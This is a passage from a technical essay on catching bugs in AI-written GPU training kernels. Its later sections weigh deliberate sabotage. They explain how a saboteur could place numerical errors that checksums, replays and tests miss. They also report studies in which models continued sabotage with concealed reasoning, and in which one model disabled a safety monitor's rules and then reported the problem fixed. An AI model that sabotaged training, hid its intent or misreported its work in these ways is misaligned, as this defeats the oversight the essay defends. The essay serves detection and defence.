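An invariant can expose a deterministic bug without a second calculation. Softmax outputs must add up to 1, but the padding fault described earlier turns a row of three zeros into three outputs of 1/4, which add up to 3/4. Other operations have weaker invariants. A mean must lie between the smallest and largest inputs. Checking this would reject a mean of 0.5 for a row of ones, but will rarely expose a mean that is 3% too low on ordinary data.

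### When replay dismisses a correct alarm

The checksum test is the most promising of the faulty-chip checks for catching wrong code, because it checks a product against a rule that every correct product must satisfy. In the earlier example, the second row of the product should be 43 and 50. If a buggy kernel returns 43 and 54 on every chip, the row adds up to 97 instead of 93, and the checksum flags it.

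AEGIS would then repeat the calculation with the same kernel, get 54 again and dismiss the alarm, as it would for a chip that always makes the same mistake. No source reports such a case, but it follows from the design. The second stage is meant to remove false alarms caused by rounding, but it also removes alarms caused by deterministic bugs.

Other parts of AEGIS would also hide the bug. If the tolerance starts at 0.5 and doubles after each flag, three flags would raise it to 4, the size of the discrepancy, and the alarms would stop until the tolerance fell again. The separate warning system compares each GPU with others performing the same operation, so an error they all share wouldn't show up as a difference.

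A checker for integer arithmetic has the same weakness. *Syndrome Decoding for Silent Data Corruption in Quantized Integer GPU Arithmetic* (2026) describes SProbe, which calculates exactly, so it needs no tolerance and can detect errors that a floating-point checksum would have to ignore. But the paper proposes finding bad GPUs by comparing each one's error rate with the fleet's. A faulty kernel would raise the rate across the whole fleet, so this comparison would not reveal it.

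A modest change could make the dismissed alarms useful. AEGIS already saves one row of the first matrix and the matching row of the product. Besides rerunning the same kernel, it could recompute that row with a separately written program. For 4,096 × 4,096 matrices, one row is 1/4,096 of the work, so even a program ten times slower would take only about 0.24% as long as the original multiplication. The results wouldn't match bit for bit, so comparing them would require a calculated tolerance like Shi's. Engineers could also count dismissed alarms by kernel, since a bug should produce them on every GPU. None of these papers tests either idea.

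The checksum must not contain the kernel's mistake. AEGIS adds up the rows of the product inside the multiplication kernel, so an AI system that rewrites the kernel may rewrite part of the check too. Suppose the new code skips the last column of $B$, both when it multiplies and when it adds up the rows of $B$. In the earlier example, each side of the check would then give 19 and 43, and the test would pass. The checksum would also miss a later mistake, such as storing the results in the wrong place.

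Small, consistent errors are even harder to catch. AEGIS's attention checksum would have missed the biased rounding that ruined Qiu and Yao's run. The checksum tests the gradient for the values, but the bias was in $\delta$, which affects only the gradients for the queries and keys. A different rule does involve $\delta$: each token's score gradients add up to zero when $\delta$ is exact.

Each error in that run was no larger than ordinary rounding, so a check based on this rule would have to average the signed differences over many calculations. AEGIS uses only their size. Suppose the differences are independent and typically about 1 in size, and a bug shifts their average by 0.01. After $N$ checks, the uncertainty in the average is about $1/\sqrt{N}$. With 160,000 checks it is 0.0025, so the shift would be four times the uncertainty and hard to mistake for chance. But correct kernels can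 also have a slight rounding bias, so the test would also flag harmless cases.

### What makes a reference independent?

A reference exposes a bug only if it doesn't contain the same mistake. Engineers can check a chip by comparing its output with that of a healthy chip running the same code, but to check a kernel they need a different program. An AI system may have written that program as well as the kernel and the test, so all three could contain the same mistake.

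Software engineers have long studied whether separately written programs share mistakes. In N-version programming, several teams write the same program independently, and the system takes a majority vote on the programs' outputs. This works best if the versions fail on different inputs. In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson had 27 programmers at two universities each write a program that decides whether to launch a missile interceptor. They ran the programs on a million random inputs and found that the versions failed together far more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

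*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI. The study used five agent systems and 23 models to write 69 programs in three programming languages. Of these, 48 passed an initial 200 tests, and 27 of those that passed made no errors on a million further inputs. But two or more programs failed together on 429 inputs, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently.

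One mistake caused most of the overlap. The program has to decide whether three points fit inside a circle of a given radius. Many versions calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but if the points form a long, flat triangle, a much smaller circle can contain them. Agents from different companies made this mistake, in different programming languages.

The published counts imply that 18 of the 48 programs failed on the same 419 inputs. If one program has this mistake, a second program picked at random from the remaining 47 shares it with probability 17/47, or about 36%. Comparing the two would miss the mistake when they share it but expose it in the other 64% of cases, so even a partly independent reference is worth having.

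Voting gave a similar result. The average number of failures fell from 387 for a single program to 131 across all possible groups of three. Ron and colleagues consider this strong evidence that the method is useful, and it certainly works against mistakes that only one program makes. But about 99% of the groups that still failed contained at least two of the 18 programs that shared a mistake, so voting did little about that mistake.

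Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues (2026), in *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code*, had twelve models write programs for 224 programming-contest problems in five languages. About 66% of pairs of programs failed the same tests significantly more often than chance would predict, and the share rose to 72% on edge cases, such as the largest allowed input. Some of this overlap arises because certain tests are harder, but shared failures weaken a comparison between two programs whatever their cause.

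Using a different model helped most. Voting among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, 44% of the gain that independent failures would have given. The share was only 24% when all five programs came from the same model. Changing the programming language made a small difference, and changing the prompt made almost none, even when it asked for an unconventional solution. Many of the twelve models are now old. Newer ones will make fewer mistakes, but their remaining mistakes may not overlap less. In this study, the stronger models' failures overlapped less with those of other models, but programs from the same strong model still tended to fail together.

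Neither experiment involved GPU kernels. A kernel's reference doesn't have to be fast, so it can be simple. A program that calculates a mean in fp64 on an ordinary processor needs only a few lines, with no blocks to pad and no threads that must wait for each other. It is therefore unlikely to share a padding fault or a race with the kernel, even if the same AI system wrote both. Both programs could still contain the same mistake about what to calculate, like the one about circles. For example, both could put a small constant in the wrong place in a normalisation formula.

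It therefore makes sense to have a different model write the reference from the mathematical definition, without seeing the kernel, and to have a person read the reference when it is short enough. The test inputs also need a separate author, because an AI system that fails to handle rows that don't fill a block when it writes a kernel may well omit them from the test too.

For a backward pass, engineers can partly avoid this problem by using a numerical derivative. They raise and lower one input slightly in an fp64 version of the forward pass, then divide the change in the output by the change in the input. This checks the gradient without a second implementation of the backward pass, but it can't reveal a mistake in the forward formula.

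An old and widely used program is not automatically a safe reference either, as the seven-year-old race in PyTorch's embedding kernel shows.

### What a reference costs during training

A reference is usually too slow to check everything, so a company would check only a sample. Suppose a training program recomputes a fraction $f$ of its steps on a reference that is $s$ times slower, and a bug affects a fraction $q$ of steps. If the comparison always detects the bug when it is present, then

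$$\text{extra work} = f s, \qquad \text{average wait} = \frac{1}{fq} \text{ steps}.$$

Recomputing 0.1% of steps on a reference implementation that is ten times slower adds $0.001 \times 10 = 1\%$ to the work. A bug present at every step is caught after 1,000 steps on average. A bug present in 1% of steps is caught after 100,000 on average, with about a 5% chance of taking more than 300,000. Many training runs would be over by then. Qiu and Yao's run failed after fewer than 7,000 steps.

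If a bug is always present, engineers can look for it in the first two steps of a run instead of waiting for a random sample. Checking those two steps takes as much compute as 20 ordinary steps, or 0.02% of a 100,000-step run. Engineers would have to repeat the check whenever they changed a kernel, and it would miss bugs that depend on later data.

Spreading the same amount of checking over individual kernel calls can find bugs much sooner. Suppose 10,000 GPUs each call a kernel ten times per step, making 100,000 calls. Checking one call in 1,000 gives 100 checks per step, so a bug that affects every call is found in the first step. A bug that affects one call in 10,000 takes about 100 steps to find. But if an error affects a single call in only 1% of steps, the average wait is still 100,000 steps.

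Checking sampled calls against a reference works well for wrong code because every GPU runs the same kernel, so a check on any GPU can find the bug. Comparing GPUs with one another would miss it for the same reason. A faulty GPU takes more sampled checks to find, since it makes only ten of the 100,000 calls and the program checks it about once every 100 steps. Occasional checks of a whole step are still necessary because checks on separate calls miss mistakes in how the program connects its kernels, such as a forgotten gradient exchange.

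The added time also depends on the reference. Shi's numoracle typically takes 80 times as long as the kernel it checks, so checking one call in 1,000 would add 8% to the kernel's running time. Checking one call in 10,000 would add 0.8% and still give ten checks per step in this example. The checks would have to run in idle time or on spare machines. Otherwise one GPU's check could delay all the others, which have to wait for its results.

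Google already uses a form of sampling. Its report *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a training program that immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements and compares checksums from each chip. The program repeated about 0.25% of steps, and 6% of those repeats revealed a hardware fault, or about one fault in every 6,700 steps.

The table converts the overhead of several methods into GPUs, assuming a job that uses 10,000. AEGIS's 0.86%, for instance, equals the work of 86 GPUs. The last column is again an inference from how the methods work.

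| Method | Extra work | Equivalent GPUs | Could it confirm a deterministic bug? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeating suspicious steps, at Google's rate | about 0.25% | 25 | No |
| AEGIS, with sampling | 0.86% | 86 | No |
| OpGuard's mode for faulty chips | up to about 1% | up to 100 | Probably not |
| Checking 0.1% of the work on a reference ten times slower | 1% | 100 | Yes |
| OpGuard's usual debugging mode, while in use | 25% to 45% | 2,500 to 4,500 | Yes, if the other run lacks the bug |
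| Running everything twice with the same code | 100% | 10,000 | No |

A company could therefore check for wrong code with about the same overhead as its current checks for faulty chips. However, the 1% is calculated from an assumed speed for the reference, whereas the figures for AEGIS and OpGuard come from real training jobs. It also leaves out the work of writing the reference and setting its tolerances.

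A company could also run the reference on steps where a replay has found no hardware fault. At Google, 94% of the repeated steps showed no such fault. Most of the suspicious measurements were probably ordinary fluctuations, but a deterministic bug triggered by unusual data would look the same. Rerunning all those steps on a reference ten times slower would add about 2.4% to the work. That is substantial, although Google reports that about 4.5% of the steps it computed were replays or rollbacks for debugging the model. This method would find only bugs that disturb the measurements, so the company would still need random checks for the rest.

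## What changes if the error is deliberate?

An AI system that writes training code could use a numerical error to make the next model worse or change how it behaves, and it could choose one that the company's checks are likely to miss.

Companies already give AI systems much of the access they would need to insert errors deliberately. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) explains that Anthropic uses Claude models to write research code, generate training data and assess new Claude models. The paper's worst case includes a Claude model that deliberately inserts bugs. A deliberate numerical error would also be easy to pass off as a mistake. In Shah and Shrestha's audit, 352 kernels failed the check on fp16 running sums, presumably all by accident, so one more failure would attract little attention.

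People have deliberately used numerical errors to cause harm, but nobody has publicly confirmed that an AI system has sabotaged training this way.

### Sabotage by people

The clearest precedent is fast16, malware from 2005. SentinelOne, the security company that identified it, reports in *fast16* that it altered floating-point calculations in a few specialised engineering programs, making their results slightly and systematically wrong. According to Zero Day's *Experts Confirm the Fast16 Malware Was Sabotaging Nuclear Weapons Tests*, Symantec researchers later found that it lowered figures in simulations of nuclear explosions, probably in Iran, so that engineers would think their designs had failed. The physicist David Albright thinks changes of 1% to 5% would not have looked unusual to them.

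Repeating a simulation on another computer in the same network would have given the same wrong answer, because fast16 spread to those machines too. SentinelOne notes that checking the calculation on a separate system would have foiled the attack. Replay also fails to expose a deterministic bug, because the bug produces the same error on every run.

The makers of fast16 had to understand the programs and the physics, and know which way a wrong number would mislead the engineers. Symantec's Vikram Thakur describes the expertise and effort this took as "massive". The effect of a deliberate error is much harder to predict in a half-trained model than in a simulation of known physics.

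ByteDance confirmed that it had fired an intern accused of interfering with AI training (Fortune, 2024), and it later sued the intern for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million). According to TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024), the company claims that the intern tampered with a research project's code in June and July 2024 because of dissatisfaction with resource allocation. ByteDance says its official projects were unaffected. Neither report establishes that the alleged tampering was numerical.

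### Would an AI system do it?

The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) tested whether four Claude models would sabotage AI research. None did so unprompted. The institute also started each model partway through a task in which earlier actions had already begun to undermine the research. Mythos Preview continued the sabotage in 7% of these cases, and the other three models did so in 0% to 4%. In most of the cases where Mythos Preview continued, its reasoning did not match its output, which suggests concealment.

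Lindner, Krakovna and Farquhar (2026) of Google DeepMind found that Gemini models misbehaved in about 2% to 3% of simulated tasks, often because they took a goal or role too far. The rate tended to fall almost to zero when the researchers made the simulations more realistic and removed nudges towards misbehaviour.

These results are fairly reassuring about sabotage that testers can recognise, but they are weaker evidence about subtle numerical errors, which a tester could easily take for honest mistakes.

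In November 2026, several developers accused Claude of sabotaging machine-learning projects in ordinary use. MadRobot's *Anthropic denies Claude secretly sabotages developers’ AI projects* (2026) describes a developer who compared two image models trained on the same artwork. The model built with Claude had trained for 24,000 steps, and the model built with Google's Gemini Neon for only 4,000. The developer then had Gemini Neon audit other projects, and reported that Claude had damaged all the code it worked on.

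Anthropic responded to complaints by saying that Claude "has not been trained to sabotage work", and attributed some of them to the model being too cautious (Levytam, *Anthropic Denies Training Claude to Sabotage Users' Work*, 2026).

The accusations don't establish sabotage. Two programs written by different AI systems can perform differently for many other reasons, and one comparison isn't enough to identify the cause. Huxiu's *刚刚，A社否认“投毒AI研究”* (2026) reports that in an experiment by Xinya Du, the gap shrank to a statistically insignificant 7% after a correction. Some accusers had pressed Claude until it confessed, but this is weak evidence, since a model may admit to almost anything under pressure. Anthropic's denial doesn't rule out sabotage either, because a model can behave in ways that nobody trained it to.

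Anthropic admitted that for two days in June 2026 it secretly limited the help Claude Fable 5 gave with some AI research. It called this a mistake. People made that decision, not the model, but some users still received deliberately restricted work without being told.

### Random errors and chosen errors

A tolerance test lets through any error below a certain size, and the harm such an error can do depends on whether someone chose it. Suppose a model's score for some answer depends on $n$ intermediate numbers, and a small error $e_i$ in one of them changes the score by $g_i e_i$. If every error has size $\tau$ and a random sign, the typical change and the largest possible change are

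$$\text{typical} = \tau\sqrt{\sum_i g_i^2}, \qquad \text{largest} = \tau\sum_i |g_i|.$$

When all the $g_i$ are equally large, the largest change is $\sqrt{n}$ times the typical one, or 64 times for 4,096 numbers. Experiments that inject random errors can therefore greatly understate the effect of the worst error of the same size.

*TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2025) measured this on finished models. Its system lets customers check whether a cloud provider ran the model they paid for, and it accepts small differences because the provider may use another type of GPU. The researchers tested the system by acting as a dishonest provider. They searched for errors that would change a model's answer to a particular wrong one while staying within the tolerance after every operation. The table shows how often they succeeded when the wrong answer was among the easiest fifth to reach.

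| How they set the tolerance | BERT-large (text) | ResNet-152 (images) | Qwen3-8B (language) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst-case rounding formula | 58.6% | 0% | 12.6% |
| Formula for random rounding errors | 0% | 0% | 2.4% |
| Three times the largest differences measured between GPUs | 0% | 0% | 0% |

The tolerances based on measured differences blocked all 1,250 attempts on each model. Failed attempts closed, on average, no more than 12% of the gap between the right answer's score and the wrong one's. The formula for random errors is the same kind as Shi's, but with $\lambda = 4$ instead of the 8 in the earlier example, so its limits are about half as wide. A loose tolerance that does no harm when errors are accidental can therefore allow a deliberate one. This makes it more worrying that programmers loosen tolerances more often than they tighten them.

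These experiments used fp32. Machine epsilon is 65,536 times larger in bf16, so ordinary rounding differences are much larger too, and the 0% result may not hold in bf16. Yao and colleagues also attacked one answer at a time, whereas an error in training code can affect the weights at every step.

In other ways, the dishonest provider had a much easier task than someone writing a kernel. It knew the finished weights and the exact input, and could pick new errors for each input. Whoever writes a training kernel has to do so before training has produced the weights. To give the finished model a particular behaviour, such as answering dangerous requests, they would have to predict how an error will affect the weights as they change over many thousands of steps. No one appears to have done this in a published experiment.

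Using rounding errors to make a model worse is more realistic than using them to give it a chosen behaviour, since accidental rounding errors have already ruined training runs. But the optimizer cancels some errors and later steps correct others, so a saboteur could not be sure of the result without trying it. For an AI system that wanted to change a model's behaviour, altering the training data would probably be more direct than introducing rounding errors, and Claude already helps generate Anthropic's training data.

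### Why published detection rates no longer apply

KernelBench's test missed 16.9% of the faults that Du and colleagues seeded, so an accidental bug of a similar kind has about a one in six chance of passing the test. A saboteur who knows the test can choose from the 1,248 faults it missed. If any of them would serve the saboteur's purpose, the chance of passing could be close to 100%. Even the best pairs of test inputs, which caught 98.0% of the faults, missed about 150.

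The same problem affects the rates for faulty chips. A defective circuit causes errors regardless of which calculations AEGIS checks or which layers it leaves out, but the author of the code might know these details and could use them to place an error where AEGIS would miss it.

Freivalds' test shows how to avoid this, because its guarantee holds for any errors that don't depend on the random column. If the program draws the column after the multiplication is finished, even someone who knows how the test works can't tailor errors to that column. Errors smaller than the tolerance can still get through.

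Random sampling of kernel calls works in a similar way. If a detectable error affects a fraction $q$ of calls, then $k$ independent random checks will find it with probability

$$1 - (1 - q)^k.$$

If an error affects 1% of calls, checking 300 calls at random gives a 95% chance of catching it at least once. That chance is the same even if the code's author knows how it is calculated, provided that the code can't detect which calls will be checked. One way to ensure this is to record the inputs and outputs of ordinary calls and choose afterwards which ones to check.

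Rarer errors are harder to find but usually do less harm. In Tyagi and colleagues' experiments, errors in up to 1% of steps made no measurable difference to the finished model. But those errors were random, so a company can't assume that a deliberate error at the same rate would be harmless.

### Defences

Keeping some test inputs secret protects against sabotage as well as against kernels that a search has unintentionally fitted to its test. The inputs can easily leak, though, as they did in three of Gallego's task descriptions. Each pass or fail also reveals a little about the hidden inputs to the code's author, so a company has to replace them from time to time. The code's author also shouldn't be able to change the tolerance without separate approval.

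An independent reference matters more when the author may be hostile, because a saboteur who writes both the kernel and the reference can deliberately make their outputs match. A saboteur can also write a test, or a checksum built into the kernel, that passes despite the error. A different author should therefore write the reference, tests and checksum, and the kernel's author should have no access to the machines that run the checks.

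A proof covers every input of a given shape, so a saboteur gains nothing by knowing which inputs a company tests. But a proof that treats numbers as exact doesn't limit rounding errors. *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) used rounding error to produce images that violated guarantees proved by neural network verification programs, and warned that such proofs offer no protection against maliciously chosen inputs or weights. A person also has to read the specification, because a saboteur could put the error there.

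A company can also keep provenance records of which AI system wrote each kernel, which tests that system had access to and who approved the result. It can store a hash of the approved version and compare it with the code that actually runs. The comparison would reveal tampering after approval, like that alleged at ByteDance, but not an error already present at approval. If engineers later confirm one deliberate error, they can use the provenance records to identify other kernels to recheck.

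### How well auditors find sabotage in research code

Companies could also ask an auditor to read the code and judge whether someone has sabotaged it. ASMR-Bench (Auditing Sabotage Bench, 2026) measures how well AI systems and people do this. It contains nine machine-learning research codebases, each with an honest version that reproduces a research finding and one or two sabotaged versions that change the finding.

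One of the codebases is for an experiment on subliminal learning, in which a model prompted to like owls passes this preference to another model through sequences of numbers. The sabotaged version used different animals and 1,000 training examples instead of 10,000, and the effect disappeared.

The auditors received a research paper and its code, which had a 50% chance of having been sabotaged. They estimated the probability of sabotage and proposed up to five fixes. Their estimates were scored by AUROC, which is the chance that an auditor gives a randomly chosen sabotaged codebase a higher probability than a randomly chosen honest one, so guessing scores 0.50.

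| Auditor | AUROC | First proposed fix was right | One of five fixes was right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, able to run experiments | 0.77 | 42% | 53% |
| People with AI help, in two hours | 0.68 | 38% | 54% |

An AUROC of 0.77 is far too low for screening large amounts of code. If the auditor's scores for sabotaged and honest codebases follow bell curves of equal width, the auditor would catch about 41% of sabotaged codebases while wrongly flagging 10% of honest ones. If one codebase in 1,000 is sabotaged, then out of 10,000 codebases the auditor would flag about four of the ten sabotaged ones and about 1,000 honest ones.

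The auditors were much better at finding mistakes in code or mathematics than at finding poor choices of data, prompts or settings. For code and mathematical mistakes, Gemini's five proposed fixes nearly always included the right one. For four of the sabotaged design choices, every auditor found the right fix less than 20% of the time. The hardest cases were those where the paper didn't mention an important choice, because the auditor had to notice the omission.

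Honest research code also contains bugs and odd choices, and these misled the auditors. Gemini 3.1 Pro, GPT-5.2 and the human auditors mostly put the chance of sabotage above 50%, and Gemini called almost everything it noticed suspicious. Claude Opus 4.6, by contrast, often put the chance below 50% even when it had proposed the correct fix. Gemini's tendency to call code suspicious is another reason to doubt the November accusations against Claude, since one of them relied on an audit by a newer Gemini model. The newer model may be better calibrated, however.

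The researchers also had AI systems write sabotaged versions. Auditors found those by Claude Opus 4.6 about as hard to tell from honest code as the human-made ones, with a best AUROC of 0.80, but easier to fix. The best auditor's first fix was right 68% of the time.

Sabotaging an experiment was also difficult. Most of the human author's ideas failed at first, because small changes to an experiment usually don't change its conclusion. The author could keep trying until something worked, but an AI system inside a company may not be able to do that without someone noticing the extra runs.

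The study used a small sample of nine codebases, and stronger models have appeared since. Its results are therefore better evidence of which kinds of sabotage are hard to find than of how well today's best auditors would do.

### Auditing the AI system instead of its code

Treutlein and colleagues tried to identify sabotaging models from their behaviour. They trained three versions of a Claude model to sabotage Anthropic's work, without training them to hide it from an audit, and prepared two harmless versions for comparison. An automated agent gave the models a wide range of tasks and produced about 2,100 transcripts. One author reviewed the results without knowing which models were which.

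The human auditor correctly identified all five within two hours. The evidence was sometimes blatant. When asked to repair a safety monitor that kept crashing, one model disabled the monitor's detection rules and reported that it had fixed the problem.

The automated agent's overall reports and average scores exposed only one of the three saboteurs. The agent had usually flagged the other two saboteurs' incriminating transcripts, but these were hard to notice among thousands of others. The human auditor identified those two by reading the highest-scoring transcripts. The harmless models were unusually erratic, which made the saboteurs harder to pick out, but the saboteurs also sometimes misbehaved outside Anthropic's work, which made them easier to catch.

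This is good evidence against a model that sabotages openly and often, but it does little to rule out one whose only sabotage is an occasional wrong number format. A grader counted some flaws in even the harmless models' answers as possible subtle sabotage. Treutlein and colleagues suggest that auditors might have to compare average performance across many tasks to find sabotage that looks like honest mistakes, and say their automated agents do not yet do this effectively.

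Such comparisons need a lot of data. Suppose 4% of a model's kernels normally contain a silent error, and the model deliberately raises this to 8% in one kind of work. Engineers would have to check about 550 kernels of each kind for an 80% chance of detecting the difference, according to the usual statistical formula, and the comparison would not reveal a single sabotaged kernel.

### From research code to kernels

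A kernel has a mathematical definition, which makes it easier to audit than a research project in one important respect. Engineers can compare its output with an fp64 reference on thousands of inputs, whereas nobody knows in advance what an honest research experiment should find. A wrong formula in a kernel also resembles the mistakes in code and mathematics that ASMR-Bench's auditors found most easily. Auditors would therefore probably catch such errors in kernels more often than ASMR-Bench's overall scores suggest, at least when the kernel is short, though they may do worse on a 7,000-line kernel.

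Choices about precision are more like the design choices that auditors missed. For example, an auditor can't judge a bf16 running sum without knowing how long the rows will be when the kernel is used. Auditors would probably make many false accusations too, because honest kernels contain so many questionable precision choices.

Engineers can reject the kernel without deciding whether the error was deliberate, but intent affects what they do next. After an honest mistake, they can repair the kernel and look for similar bugs. If they suspect sabotage, they also have to recheck the author's other work, using tests and references that the author did not write.
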